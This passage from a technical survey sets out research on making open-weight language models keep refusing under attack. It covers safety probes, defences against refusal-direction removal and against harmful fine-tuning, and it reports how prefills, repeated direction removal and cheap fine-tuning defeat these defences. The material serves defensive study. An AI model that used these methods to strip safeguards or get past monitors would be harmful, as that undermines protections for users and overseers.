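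1 − 0.995⁴⁰ ≈ 0.18

The measured rates were much lower, even though a single flag at any point counted as an over-refusal. On seven ordinary benchmarks, including mathematics, coding and general knowledge, the probe wrongly flagged at most 1.8% of Gemma-2-9B's answers. These figures cover only the check, which does not reduce the model's own refusals. Without the check, Gemma-2-9B already refused 14.0% of the XSTest requests.

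The probe adds little work because the model has already processed the answer and only has to process a few extra tokens. Zhang and colleagues measured about 25 milliseconds and 2–3 megabytes of memory per check, whatever the length of the answer. A separate guard model of similar size needed nearly 500 milliseconds and 938 megabytes to check a 10,000-token answer.

That comparison assumes a guard model that reads the whole text again. Newer guard models check an answer token by token. *Run One, Get Two* (Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar, 2026) compares one of these with a probe on the model's activations and with ToRA, the paper's own method. ToRA adds a small trained safety checker that shares most of the model's computation. All three monitored Qwen3-0.6B or the text given to it. The table shows results with the checks set to flag at most 5% of safe validation answers.

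| Check | Unsafe answers detected | Added time per token |
|---|---|---|
| Separate streaming guard | 84.7% | 85.9% |
| Probe on the model's activations | 71.8% | 1.6% |
| ToRA | 83.6% | 3.5% |

The probe in this comparison reads the model's activations while the model writes, without an inserted header, and it missed the largest share of unsafe answers. That fits the claim that ordinary answer tokens carry a weaker signal, although the test didn't include Any-Depth Alignment. Even the separate guard missed about 15% of the unsafe answers. The near-perfect results on long prefills may be partly due to how blatant those texts were. According to *FreoStream* (2026), streaming guards often stop sensitive but harmless answers and become less reliable under attack, because they must judge a text before seeing how it ends.

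### Results after fine-tuning

Companies often fine-tune open-weight models, which can accidentally weaken their safety training. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the checks survive this. Fifty steps of training on ordinary instructions cut the recovery-trained Gemma-2-9B's refusal rate after a 100-token prefill from 90% to 10%. The probe still caught over 99% after 1,000 steps. When the training data were harmful, it caught about 90% on Gemma-2-9B and nearly all on Llama-2-7B.

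Fine-tuning Gemma-2-9B on ordinary instructions made the probe more vulnerable to attacks on the request. One automated attack got past the probe in 2% of cases before fine-tuning and in 34–50% afterwards, depending on the number of steps. Running the check with the original weights while the fine-tuned model wrote the answer lowered this to 16–38%. Fine-tuning on harmful data weakened the probe less, and the same attack succeeded in 6–20% of cases. A company that fine-tunes a model should therefore test the probe again, and perhaps retrain it, even if its data are harmless.

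### Checks during reasoning

The long prefills were harmful answers, not hostile reasoning traces. For gpt-oss-120b, the inserted header started the final answer, skipping the reasoning stage. Skipping that stage might help against a hostile trace, because the model would judge the text afresh without reasoning further, but the researchers didn't test this.

Other methods intervene in the reasoning trace. *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026) inserts short safety reminders while the model reasons. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) monitors each reasoning step and adds a steering phrase when the estimated safety falls below a threshold. It reports that intervening in the first few steps is enough. However, in an outside audit by Ri and colleagues, the three inference-time methods tested either had little effect or reduced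 harmful answers but increased over-refusal.

### Who runs the check

The main objection to Any-Depth Alignment is that whoever runs the weights can leave it out, because separate software inserts the header and the released model works well without it. ToRA has the same limitation. It was designed so that the model's output is identical with the check on or off, which is convenient for honest users but also means that an attacker loses nothing by removing it.

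Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't guarantee safety when end users control the model. They recommend it for operators who control the software around the model.

The check is still useful when a company hosts an open-weight model for customers. The company can run the probe on every answer, including those that begin with a customer's prefill. It has to hold back each stretch of text until the probe has checked it, or some harmful tokens will reach the customer first. An honest person running a model at home could also use the check against malicious text in a document or web page. Someone who downloads the model to get harmful answers has no reason to install the check.

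Against that attacker, the research is useful for what it reveals about the model. A model can keep writing a harmful answer while its activations, read at the right tokens, show that the answer is harmful. The model still has the knowledge it needs to refuse, and training could in principle make it act on that knowledge. Kwon's experiments suggest that this won't be simple. Adding the direction that represents harm back into the answer's activations restored 42% of refusals on new requests, compared with 13% for a random direction of the same size.

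### Checks trained into the weights

Several groups have trained models to perform a similar check themselves. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024) teaches a model to produce a reset token when it detects that its partial answer is unsafe, and then to write a safe answer. The unsafe part remains in the model's output until the surrounding software deletes it, so anyone running the model can read it. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) has the model name the type of violation and go back a chosen number of tokens instead of starting again.

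These methods build the decision to stop into the weights, but the attacker still controls how the software picks tokens. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) presents this control as a feature because it lets an operator make the correction tokens for a particular policy more or less likely during sampling. A private user can use the same control to make corrections less likely.

In *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025) train the model to mark harmful text without changing what it writes. During training, they place a "red flag" token at a random point in each harmful answer and teach the model to predict it at any position up to that point. The operator withholds an answer if the token's probability passes a threshold. If either a refusal or a flag counts as a success, the method stopped nearly all prefill attacks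 on three open-weight models, and nearly all attacks that sampled up to 16 answers. The researchers don't consider it applicable when the attacker has the weights, because a flag doesn't make a harmful answer less usable.

None of this work makes the header check a safeguard that constrains someone running the model privately. Recovery training comes closest because the model itself continues with a refusal, so no outside software has to act on a signal. But its effect weakens with length, and ordinary fine-tuning can undo it.

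Direction removal may also damage the signal these checks depend on. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) reports that models no longer reliably recognized their own refusals after this edit. Xhonneux and colleagues found that their flag survived the edit in Llama-3.2-3B but not in Mistral or Phi-3.5. Zhang and colleagues did not test their probe on models edited this way.

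## Weight-level experiments: keeping refusal when its direction is removed

Recovery training and header checks both rely on the model still being able to refuse or detect harm. Direction removal attacks that ability. Since 2024, several groups have tried to make refusal survive this edit, mostly in chat models of up to 14 billion parameters.

### Why one direction is easy to delete

An activation contains thousands of numbers, but its component along any one direction is a single number. In an ordinary chat model, the component along the refusal direction is high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones, and later layers use it to help determine whether the model refuses.

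Suppose an activation had only two components, with the refusal signal first and everything else second. A harmful request might produce (6, 3) and a harmless one (1, 3). If an attacker sets the first component to zero, both become (0, 3), so later layers process them identically and the model can't refuse only the harmful one. The second component is unchanged, so the model keeps most of its other abilities.

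An attack through text has to work on each request, and it leaves the refusal mechanism in place, so the model may still recover and refuse. Removing the refusal direction requires no persuasive text. The attacker edits the model once, the edit affects every later request, and anyone can copy the edited model.

Text attacks and removing the refusal direction have similar effects on a model's activations. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) tested four text attacks on three chat models. All four shifted the activations of harmful requests away from refusal, roughly along the refusal direction. When the researchers restored the original component along that direction, the attacks mostly stopped working. A model that can refuse without the direction might therefore resist text attacks too. However, the four attacks did not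 include prefills, and later experiments suggest that models need separate training to resist those.

### Training refusal to persist without the direction

Yu and colleagues built their defence, ReFAT, on this result. They fine-tune a model to refuse harmful requests while suppressing the refusal direction in a random share p of cases:

L = −p · E[log P(y | x, direction suppressed)] − (1 − p) · E[log P(y | x)] − E[log P(y′ | x′)]

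Here x is a harmful request and y a refusal, while x′ is a harmless request and y′ a helpful answer. The first term trains the model to refuse without relying on the refusal direction. Training also changes this direction, so the researchers recompute it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. The finished model runs with nothing suppressed.

ReFAT lowered the attack success rate after direction removal from 53.3% to 10.4% on Llama-3-8B, from 85.6% to 21.1% on Mistral-7B, and from 92.8% to 18.8% on Gemma-7B. The models answered nearly as many harmless XSTest requests as before, with the largest drop on Mistral-7B, from 92.4% to 88.4%. Some optimized text attacks still succeeded, including ones that pushed the model into Italian or slang, which were rare in the instructions used to compute the direction.

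*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepRefusal, which suppresses the refusal direction more irregularly. The method computes the direction once, from the original model. During training it selects each layer with probability 0.5, then each token within the selected layers with the same probability, so the direction is missing from about a quarter of all layer and token combinations. It also adds recovery examples like those of Qi and colleagues, with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal.

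| Model | Direction removal, original | Direction removal, DeepRefusal | Prefill, original | Prefill, DeepRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 92.5% | 0.2% | 86.8% | 0.4% |
| Gemma-7B | 78.9% | 0.0% | 17.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 90.4% | 36.9% | 30.1% | 0.0% |

On Llama-2-7B, attacks that removed the original model's refusal direction never succeeded, but attacks that removed a direction measured on the defended model succeeded 36.9% of the time. The defended model had learned to refuse without the original direction, but its refusals partly depended on a new one.

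Xie and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B without the recovery examples. Attacks that removed the refusal direction then succeeded in 0.0% of cases, while prefilling attacks succeeded in 83.7%. A model that still refuses after its refusal direction is removed does not automatically return to refusing in the middle of an answer, so it needs training for both.

The protection also raised over-refusal. Without suppression in training, Llama-3-8B refused 20.0% of a set of harmless requests chosen to provoke refusals. Suppression with a probability of 0.3 raised this to 23.5%, but attacks that removed the refusal direction still succeeded 73.5% of the time. A probability of 0.5 reduced the attack's success rate to 3.3% and raised over-refusal to 28.5%. At a probability of 1, the model refused half of the harmless requests.

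The two groups got different results from recomputing the refusal direction during training. Xie and colleagues, following ReFAT, found that attacks that remove the direction succeeded 75.8% of the time on Llama-3-8B, while Yu and colleagues had reported 10.4% for the same model. The method may therefore depend heavily on details of the training.

### Spreading refusal over a longer answer

Most models refuse in one or two stock sentences. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that this uniformity concentrates the refusal signal in one direction. They had GPT-4o write longer refusals to 4,289 harmful requests. Each response begins with a neutral overview of the topic, then refuses explicitly and gives an ethical reason. They fine-tuned three models on these refusals and 5,711 ordinary helpful answers.

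| Model | Refusals after direction removal, original | Refusals after direction removal, extended refusal | Coherent answers after direction removal, extended refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 20.7% | 92.7% | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.1% | 90.9% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.6% | 96.7% | 96.2% |

The original models stayed fully coherent after the edit, but the retrained ones did not. Llama-2-7B also lost almost five points on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Abu Shairah and colleagues take this as a sign that refusal is now entangled with other abilities, so removing it does more damage to the model.

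A simpler possible explanation is that the refusal signal is still concentrated in one direction, but later in the answer, where nobody looked for it. The attack measures the direction before the answer starts, when the retrained model is about to write a neutral overview. The experiments also do not measure over-refusal or check whether the overviews contain anything useful to an attacker.

### Hiding or faking the signal

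Two defences from 2026 try to stop the attacker from finding the refusal direction. One, AMRA (Truong, 2026, *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*), replaces the refusal signal with small random patterns, called aliases, and adjusts later layers to respond to the aliases as they did to the original signal. It edits the weights directly, without fine-tuning.

Truong measures refusal with an unbounded score, where higher means more refusal. Llama-3-8B scored 10.0 before any attack. After direction removal, it scored 7.8 with AMRA and 5.7 without it. Gemma-2-9B scored 7.1 before any attack. After direction removal, it scored −1.3 with AMRA and −16.0 without it, so the protected model still lost much of its refusal. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 56.2% to 33.6%.

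Truong points out that AMRA is useless if the unprotected model is already public, because an attacker can edit that version instead. The same is true of every other defence against weight edits, so developers have to apply these defences before the model's first release.

Decoy Direction Optimization leaves the refusal signal in place and adds a larger false one. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, choose a few neurons that contribute little to the model and rewire them to respond to the refusal signal. If a is the strength of that signal, each neuron adds

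s · βa² · σ(βa) · u

to the model's activations. Here u is the decoy, a direction at right angles to the refusal direction, and s and β are fixed numbers. The function σ is close to 0 when βa is strongly negative and close to 1 when it is strongly positive. The neuron therefore writes a large decoy when the refusal signal is strong and almost nothing when it is strongly negative.

An attacker who compares average activations for harmful and harmless requests then finds mostly the decoy. Suppose the difference between the averages has length 1 along the refusal direction and 10 along the decoy. The attacker's direction overlaps with the true one by only

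1 / √(1² + 10²) ≈ 0.10

where 1 would mean that they are the same. Random decoys were not enough, and direction removal still succeeded 72.3% of the time. The researchers therefore optimized the decoys against a simulated attack. On Llama-3-8B, this reduced the attack success rate from 85.1% to 1.8%. It was below 10% in all six model families in the main experiments, and each optimization run took about two minutes on one graphics processor.

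An attacker who expects decoys can remove the first direction, measure again and repeat. Over up to eight rounds, this attack succeeded 65% of the time against decoys, compared with 60% against ReFAT and 58% against the best of the trained defences that Muhamed and colleagues tested in the same way. Decoys did better against an automated tool that searches for effective weight edits, reducing its success rate from 88.7% to 18%.

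These tests also check ReFAT independently. Plain direction removal succeeded only 4.4% of the time against it, which supports Yu and colleagues' main result, but the automated tool succeeded 85.3% of the time. The ReFAT model also answered only 60.4% of harmless XSTest requests, compared with 94.8% for the undefended model, so it was much more cautious than the original paper suggests.

### Making harmful and harmless requests overlap

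With ReFAT or DeepRefusal, harmful and harmless requests still produce clearly different activations, so an attacker can measure a new direction on the defended model. *INSEP*, which Brugere, Jiang and colleagues at J.P. Morgan released in November 2026, tries to remove that difference. It trains a model until the activations for both kinds of request overlap along the direction an attacker would estimate, while still refusing the harmful ones.

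Let p(x) be the component of request x's activation along the refusal direction, measured at the last token of the prompt. The separability score for a layer is

d = (mean of p for harmful requests − mean of p for harmless requests)² / (variance of p for harmful requests + variance of p for harmless requests)

If the means are 5 and 1 and both variances are 1, the score is 16 / 2 = 8. If training brings the means to 2.0 and 1.8 with the same variances, the score falls to 0.04 / 2 = 0.02. Shrinking all the activations equally doesn't lower the score. In the first example, halving them would halve the distance between the means but divide the variances by four, so the score would still be 4 / 0.5 = 8.

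At each training step, the method draws 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and selects the 64 of each that are easiest to tell apart. Training on these hardest cases stops the model from mixing up typical requests while leaving unusual ones easy to distinguish. Because an activation has more dimensions than the batch has requests, some direction would perfectly separate any selection. The method therefore first fixes the axis along which harmful requests lie farthest from the harmless average relative to their spread.

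Once every request has a position on that axis, the most separable set of 64 is always a run of consecutive requests in the sorted list. Each class has 65 possible runs, so the program only has to compare 65² = 4,225 pairs. Checking every possible subset would mean going through about 10³⁷ subsets for each class.

The method then recomputes the refusal direction from the selected requests and updates a small set of added weights to minimize

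L = λ(d) · d / d₀ + λ(r) · R + λ(c) · C + λ(p) · P

Here d₀ is the separability before training, and the λs set the weight of each term. By default, d comes from the layer where separability is highest. R is the loss on the model's own earlier refusals of harmful requests, and C is the loss on its own earlier answers to harmless ones. Without R and C, the model could most easily make the two kinds of request look alike by answering everything or refusing everything. P trains the model to refuse after one of 86 openings that agree to help.

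Brugere and colleagues checked what had changed inside Llama-3.2-1B. Before training, the refusal direction ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one 99.7% of the time. Afterwards it did so 48.8% of the time, which is about chance. The best linear classifier could still tell the two apart with an AUROC of 0.999, so the distinction was still present in the model, but no longer along the direction that attackers usually measure.

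An attacker could try removing the direction that this classifier uses. On a harm scale from 0 to 1, that attack scored only 0.036 against INSEP, about the same as ordinary direction removal at 0.032. On the undefended model, it scored 0.395 and ordinary removal scored 0.540, so the direction that best separates the requests matters less for refusal than the one ordinary removal targets. It already separated the requests in the first layer of the untrained model, so it probably reflects their topic or wording.

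### Seven defences against five attacks

Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six other defences on eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. Besides ReFAT and AMRA, they tested ART, which trains a model to keep refusing after direction removal. The other three have broader aims. Representation rerouting redirects activations associated with harmful answers, latent adversarial training prepares a model for disturbances to its activations, and Booster defends against harmful fine-tuning.

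Four of the attacks edit the weights, and the fifth is a prefill. The researchers trained each defence three times and repeated three of the weight edits with three samples of requests. A classifier scored how far the answers complied with harmful requests. They combined this harm score with measures of quality:

composite = (1 − harm) × min(coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × min(1, MMLU / original MMLU)

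Coherence is the share of answers that are well-formed text, and directness is the share that address the question. Because the score takes the minimum, a model that rarely refuses still scores low if its answers are incoherent.

For INSEP on Qwen2.5-7B, average harm over the five attacks was 0.075. The lowest of the three quality measures was 0.936, and MMLU did not fall. The composite was therefore (1 − 0.075) × 0.936 × 1, or about 0.865. The table gives each defence's average over all the models it ran on.

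| Defence | Average harm | Composite, average harm | Composite, strongest attack only |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.083 | 0.799 | 0.741 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.308 | 0.563 | 0.323 |
| ART | 0.352 | 0.556 | 0.403 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.225 | 0.517 | 0.215 |
| Booster | 0.377 | 0.474 | 0.225 |
| None | 0.499 | 0.469 | 0.170 |
| ReFAT | 0.586 | 0.391 | 0.230 |
| AMRA | 0.162 | 0.378 | 0.326 |

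INSEP had the best average-harm composite on all eight models. The last column is closer to the real threat, because an attacker will use whichever attack works best. INSEP lost little in that column, while latent adversarial training lost more than half of its score. INSEP was weakest on Mistral-7B, where harm was between 0.23 and 0.37 depending on the attack. It also raised over-refusal on Phi-4 from about 10% to 22%.

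Harm alone is a poor measure because the harm classifier counts gibberish, evasion and blanket refusal as safe, so a broken model can score better than a working one. AMRA had the second-lowest average harm but the lowest composite score. On Gemma-2-2B, its harm score was 0.007, but only 17% of its answers addressed the question and 19% were coherent. Latent adversarial training scored 0.003 for harm on Llama-3.2-1B, but the resulting model refused almost nine in ten harmless requests.

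INSEP can break a model in the same way. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B without the term for helpful answers, average harm was about 0.03, lower than with the full method. But over-refusal rose to 29%, only about 58% of the answers addressed the question, and the composite score fell from 0.878 to 0.486.

The size of INSEP's lead is less certain than its rank. Its own developers ran the comparison, and they had to rebuild ReFAT, ART and AMRA from the papers. Models trained with their version of ReFAT were more harmful on average than models with no defence, whereas Muhamed and colleagues found that a published ReFAT model resisted plain direction removal well. The two tests used different models, and the rebuilt version also used different training data from the original.

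Tuning also made a difference when Brugere and colleagues tried 100 configurations of each of five defences on Qwen2.5-7B. The best reported composite score rose from 0.459 to 0.763 for representation rerouting and from 0.416 to 0.743 for AMRA. INSEP scored 0.864 with its default settings and 0.949 after tuning. Even the tuned rerouting model had a harm score of 0.824 under plain direction removal, so it failed almost completely against that attack despite its good average. The comparison did not include DeepRefusal, extended refusal or Decoy Direction Optimization.

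### Prefills against hardened models

A model can respond very differently to a weight edit than to inserted text, as these harm scores for four of the defences on Qwen2.5-7B show.

| Defence | Direction removal | Prefill |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.801 | 0.101 |
| INSEP | 0.052 | 0.022 |
| ART | 0.160 | 0.302 |
| ReFAT | 0.734 | 0.528 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.608 | 0.002 |

ART shows the clearest trade-off. It reduced harm from direction removal by four fifths but tripled harm from prefills, even though its training includes harmful openings. ReFAT gave little protection and made prefills five times as harmful. Latent adversarial training almost eliminated harm from prefills but left the model vulnerable to direction removal.

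ART increased prefill harm on three of the eight models, the three that had resisted prefills best before the training. ReFAT increased it on every model except Mistral-7B, which had started out the most vulnerable. This may be because the new training partly overwrites protection that the developer had built in. A company that hardens a model against weight edits should therefore test prefills again, even if the original model resisted them well.

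INSEP had an advantage in this test because its training includes prefills, though not the same ones. Without the prefill training term, its prefill harm on Qwen2.5-7B was 0.062, still below the undefended model's. Adding that term to ReFAT reduced its prefill harm from 0.532 to 0.199, about twice the undefended level. All of these prefills were the openings of answers, so the results don't show how the models would handle a hostile reasoning trace.

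### Whether refusal has one direction

A defence built around a single direction may seem stronger than it is if refusal has several. Arditi and colleagues largely stopped refusals by removing one direction, but *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports a distinct direction for each category of refusal. Brugere and colleagues cite work by Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), who found several directions that influence refusal independently and multi-dimensional regions they call concept cones.

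The disagreement is partly about what counts as a separate mechanism. Steering a model along any of the category directions produces nearly the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. Brugere and colleagues conclude that these directions affect how a model refuses more than whether it refuses. On that reading, an ordinary model has many styles of refusal, but something close to a single mechanism controls whether it refuses.

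Results differ for defended models. Removing a single direction can be enough to disable refusal in an ordinary model, even if other directions could support refusal. After DeepRefusal, Llama-2-7B had a new direction that an attacker could find. Attackers also made progress against decoys by removing several directions in turn. Against INSEP, the strongest attack on four of the eight models removed many local directions at once, although its average harm was only 0.113.

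*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), a study of removal methods, describes the evidence for the single-direction account as mixed and discusses a newer method that doesn't use a direction. Every weight edit in INSEP's comparison worked by removing directions.

### Stronger attackers

INSEP's standard training covers only the last token of the prompt. When the attacker could also search the four tokens before it, worst-case harm on Llama-3.2-1B was 0.328, compared with 0.795 for the undefended model. Training at all five positions reduced worst-case harm to 0.133 but took more than three times as many steps.

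The attackers in the main comparison drew their example requests largely from the same public collections as INSEP's training data. This overlap seems to matter little, because direction removal on Llama-3.2-1B produced a harm score of only 0.033 when the examples came from an unrelated collection.

A larger gap is that nobody optimized the direction itself against the defended model. Brugere and colleagues re-estimated it from average activations, which INSEP is designed to make uninformative, or searched over ways of removing it. An attacker could instead search directly for the direction whose removal weakens refusal most. They acknowledge that they did not test this and that their method makes removing refusal harder but not impossible. They also ran each attack separately, so the results don't cover a prefill used on an edited model.

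Fine-tuning is outside the scope of most of this work. Xie and colleagues exclude it explicitly, and Muhamed and colleagues assume an attacker who doesn't use it. Brugere and colleagues left it out of their main comparison but ran one small test on Llama-3.2-1B. After 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning, the harm score was 0.717 with INSEP and 0.727 with no defence.

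## Training experiments: resisting harmful fine-tuning

Most defences against direction removal do not address fine-tuning, but other researchers treat it as the main threat. Some train the model so that further training on harmful data fails or damages the model. Others remove dangerous subjects from the data before training begins.

### Why fine-tuning removes a safeguard

Fine-tuning repeats one small update many times. For a harmful request x and a harmful answer y, the attacker computes the loss ℓ(θ) = −log P(y | x), where θ stands for the model's weights, and then changes the weights:

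θ ← θ − η · ∇ℓ(θ)

The gradient ∇ℓ points in the direction that increases the loss fastest, so a step in the opposite direction makes the harmful answer more likely. The learning rate η sets the step size.

A few steps of fine-tuning are often enough to undo safety training because the model already learned the subject in pretraining, and safety training mainly changed how it begins an answer. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, note that attackers who fine-tune a model often remove its refusals rather than teach it anything new. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, cite an experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model that customers could fine-tune. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples undid its safety training for less than $0.20.

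A model that gives no harmful answers may have the dangerous knowledge but refuse to use it, or it may lack the knowledge altogether. Ordinary use may not reveal the difference, but fine-tuning does. If the model has the knowledge, the attacker only has to change its behaviour, and the training examples need not contain the dangerous facts. Otherwise, the attacker has to find those facts, put them in the training data and train until the model has learned them.

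Unlearning methods fall somewhere in between. They are meant to remove knowledge from a finished model, but they often only hide it.

### Simulating the attack during training

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which repeatedly attacks a model during training and adjusts it so that the attacks work less well. They assume an attacker who won't spend a large fraction of the original training cost, because anyone with that budget could train a model without safeguards.

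The method starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning or refusal training, and minimizes

λ(TR) · E[ L(TR)(attack(θ)) ] + λ(retain) · L(retain)(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the weights a simulated attacker gets by fine-tuning θ on harmful data. L(TR) measures how harmful the attacked model is, and E averages over several kinds of attack. L(retain) is meant to preserve ordinary behaviour, and combines the usual prediction loss on harmless text with the squared distance between the model's activations on that text and their earlier values. The two λs set the balance between L(TR) and L(retain).

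In each round, the program fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps and measures L(TR) at points during those steps. Calculating exactly how a change to the original weights would alter the result would take too much computation, so the program computes the gradient at the attacked copy's weights and applies it directly to the original weights.

The choice of L(TR) mattered a great deal. Models trained to maximize the attacker's own loss learned to raise it for the first few steps of an attack, after which it quickly fell. For dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues instead maximized the entropy of the attacked model's predictions, so that the model spread its probability over many possible next tokens. The attacker's loss then stayed high throughout the simulated attack.

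They applied the method to Llama-3-8B separately for each of three subjects, then ran 24 to 26 fine-tuning attacks on each version. The attacks ran for 500 steps by default. The table gives accuracy on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of expert knowledge used as a proxy for knowledge of weapons. Guessing would score 25%. RMU is an earlier unlearning method.

| Subject | No defence | RMU, before attacks | RMU, average after attacks | TAR, before attacks | TAR, average after attacks |
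|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 31.2% | 64.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 27.5% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

RMU looked almost as good as TAR before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning restored nearly all of the knowledge that RMU had hidden. With TAR, most of the knowledge stayed hidden after fine-tuning.

The method was much less effective at preserving refusals. In the refusal version, L(TR) rewards the attacked model for preferring a refusal to a harmful answer. After five fine-tuning attacks, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the original model.

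TAR also did worse than these averages against some attacks. Its protection varied when the attacker trained only a small set of added weights or chose learning rates unlike those in the simulations. It also depended on which attacks the researchers had simulated. One kind of attack, which began with harmless data, raised biosecurity accuracy to 58.7%, but the figure fell to 29.7% once the researchers included a short version of that attack in training.

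Tamirisa and colleagues later corrected their evaluation. A software bug had made the test attacks present their data in orders that the simulated attacks had already used. After the fix, the protection still held for 500 steps, but at 1,000 steps it varied from run to run.

### Making harmful training destructive

When TAR kept dangerous knowledge hidden after an attack, the attacked model also did badly on ordinary questions. Tamirisa and colleagues consider this acceptable because the attacker is responsible for keeping the model useful. Wang, Zhu and Wang made such damage the aim of their method, SEAM, which trains a model so that harmful fine-tuning ruins its general abilities.

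Let g(a) be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and g(b) the gradient of the loss on harmless ones. SEAM's central term is the cosine of the angle between them:

L(sd) = g(a) · g(b) / ( ‖g(a)‖ ‖g(b)‖ )

It is 1 when the gradients point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Training minimizes it. An attacker's step changes the weights by −η g(a), which changes the loss on harmless answers by approximately

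−η · g(a) · g(b)

If g(a) = (1, 0), g(b) = (−0.8, 0.6) and η = 0.1, the cosine is −0.8, and a training step towards harmful answers raises the harmless loss by 0.08, making the model worse at harmless tasks.

The full loss has two more terms:

L = L(ul) + α · L(up) + β · L(sd)

L(ul) pushes the model away from harmful answers, so an attacker needs more steps to reach them and does more damage to the model along the way. L(up) trains the model to refuse harmful requests, using refusals written by GPT-4o. Without L(up), the model's general abilities collapsed before any attack. L(sd) makes the model self-destruct, since attacks left its general abilities largely intact when this term was removed.

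In one test on Llama-2-7B, the researchers trained SEAM on seven categories of harm and attacked the model with examples from other categories. They raised the learning rate from attack 1 to attack 5. The harmfulness score comes from a classifier, and general ability is measured as the average score on four benchmarks.

| Attack | Harmfulness, undefended | Harmfulness, SEAM | General ability, undefended | General ability, SEAM |
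|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 3.8% | 51.6% | 50.9% |
| 1 (weakest) | 27.1% | 11.7% | 51.9% | 49.7% |
| 2 | 78.5% | 1.5% | 50.2% | 47.7% |
| 3 | 79.2% | 0.0% | 49.1% | 37.3% |
| 4 | 79.6% | 0.0% | 48.8% | 33.7% |
| 5 (strongest) | 77.5% | 0.0% | 48.9% | 26.6% |

After the strongest attack, the protected model scored at about the level of guessing on some tests. A harmfulness score of zero from such a model is weak evidence that it refuses harmful requests, because nonsense also counts as harmless. However, a model that writes nonsense is also useless to the attacker.

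Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10% while its general ability stays above 30%. Attack 1 is the more troubling one because it succeeded by that standard despite being the weakest, although it did far less harm than it did to the undefended model.

Mixing harmless examples into the attack also weakens SEAM's self-destruct mechanism, since they pull the weights back towards useful behaviour. When one example in five was harmful, SEAM still gave strong protection, with harmfulness reaching 9.5% compared with 76.6% for the undefended model. However, the model's general ability stayed at 50.8%, so it did not self-destruct. Wang and colleagues tried a few other adaptive attacks, which also failed. They leave to future work attacks that pursue one harmful task while preserving the model's abilities.

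### Slowing the attack down

A third approach slows the attacker's training without preventing it. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) presents a version called BECON. It builds on the condition number, κ, the ratio of the loss's greatest curvature to its smallest. When κ is large, the loss resembles a long, narrow valley, and a step small enough to stay within the steep walls makes little progress along the floor.

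For a simple bowl-shaped loss with condition number κ, a standard result limits the squared distance to the best weights after t steps to (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ times its starting value. After 100 steps, less than 0.003% of the squared distance remains if κ = 10, but up to 90% may remain if κ = 1,000. Because this is only an upper limit, training can be slow when κ is high, but it doesn't have to be. An attacker can still make fast progress if the harmful loss is steep near the released weights.

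BECON therefore also flattens the harmful loss around those weights. It minimizes

L(align) + λ₁ · L(plateau) + λ₂ · minₖ ‖gₖ‖² − λ₃ · maxₖ ‖gₖ‖²

L(align) is the usual loss on refusals. L(plateau) measures how far one small harmful training step would reduce the harmful loss, giving extra weight to the examples the step affects most. The last two terms approximate κ with less compute. The program splits each batch of harmful examples into small groups, computes a gradient gₖ for each group, and shrinks the smallest gradient while enlarging the largest.

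The plateau term seems to provide most of the benefit. In a test where a fifth of the fine-tuning data was harmful, ordinary safety training left 23.9% of answers harmful. The condition-number terms alone reduced this to 20.1%, the plateau term alone to 10.4%, and both together to 3.7%.

The harder test used only harmful data and let the attacker train longer. The table shows the share of Llama-2-7B's answers that were harmful after different numbers of passes through the data. RepNoise trains the model's internal representations of harmful text to resemble random noise.

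| Defence | 5 passes | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 42.6% | 50.6% | 54.5% | 55.1% | 54.9% |
| RepNoise | 13.0% | 16.3% | 15.7% | 43.4% | 55.8% |
| Booster | 1.4% | 2.6% | 24.3% | 48.8% | 51.9% |
| BECON | 1.0% | 3.4% | 27.5% | 50.2% | 52.5% |

After 100 passes, the choice of defence hardly mattered. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON "slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it". Booster, an older and simpler method, did slightly better than BECON at most attack lengths but slightly worse at most learning rates. Most of these figures come from single runs, which can be unreliable. When the researchers repeated the 20-pass test with three random seeds, RepNoise averaged 32.3% and BECON 25.6%, the reverse of their order in the table.

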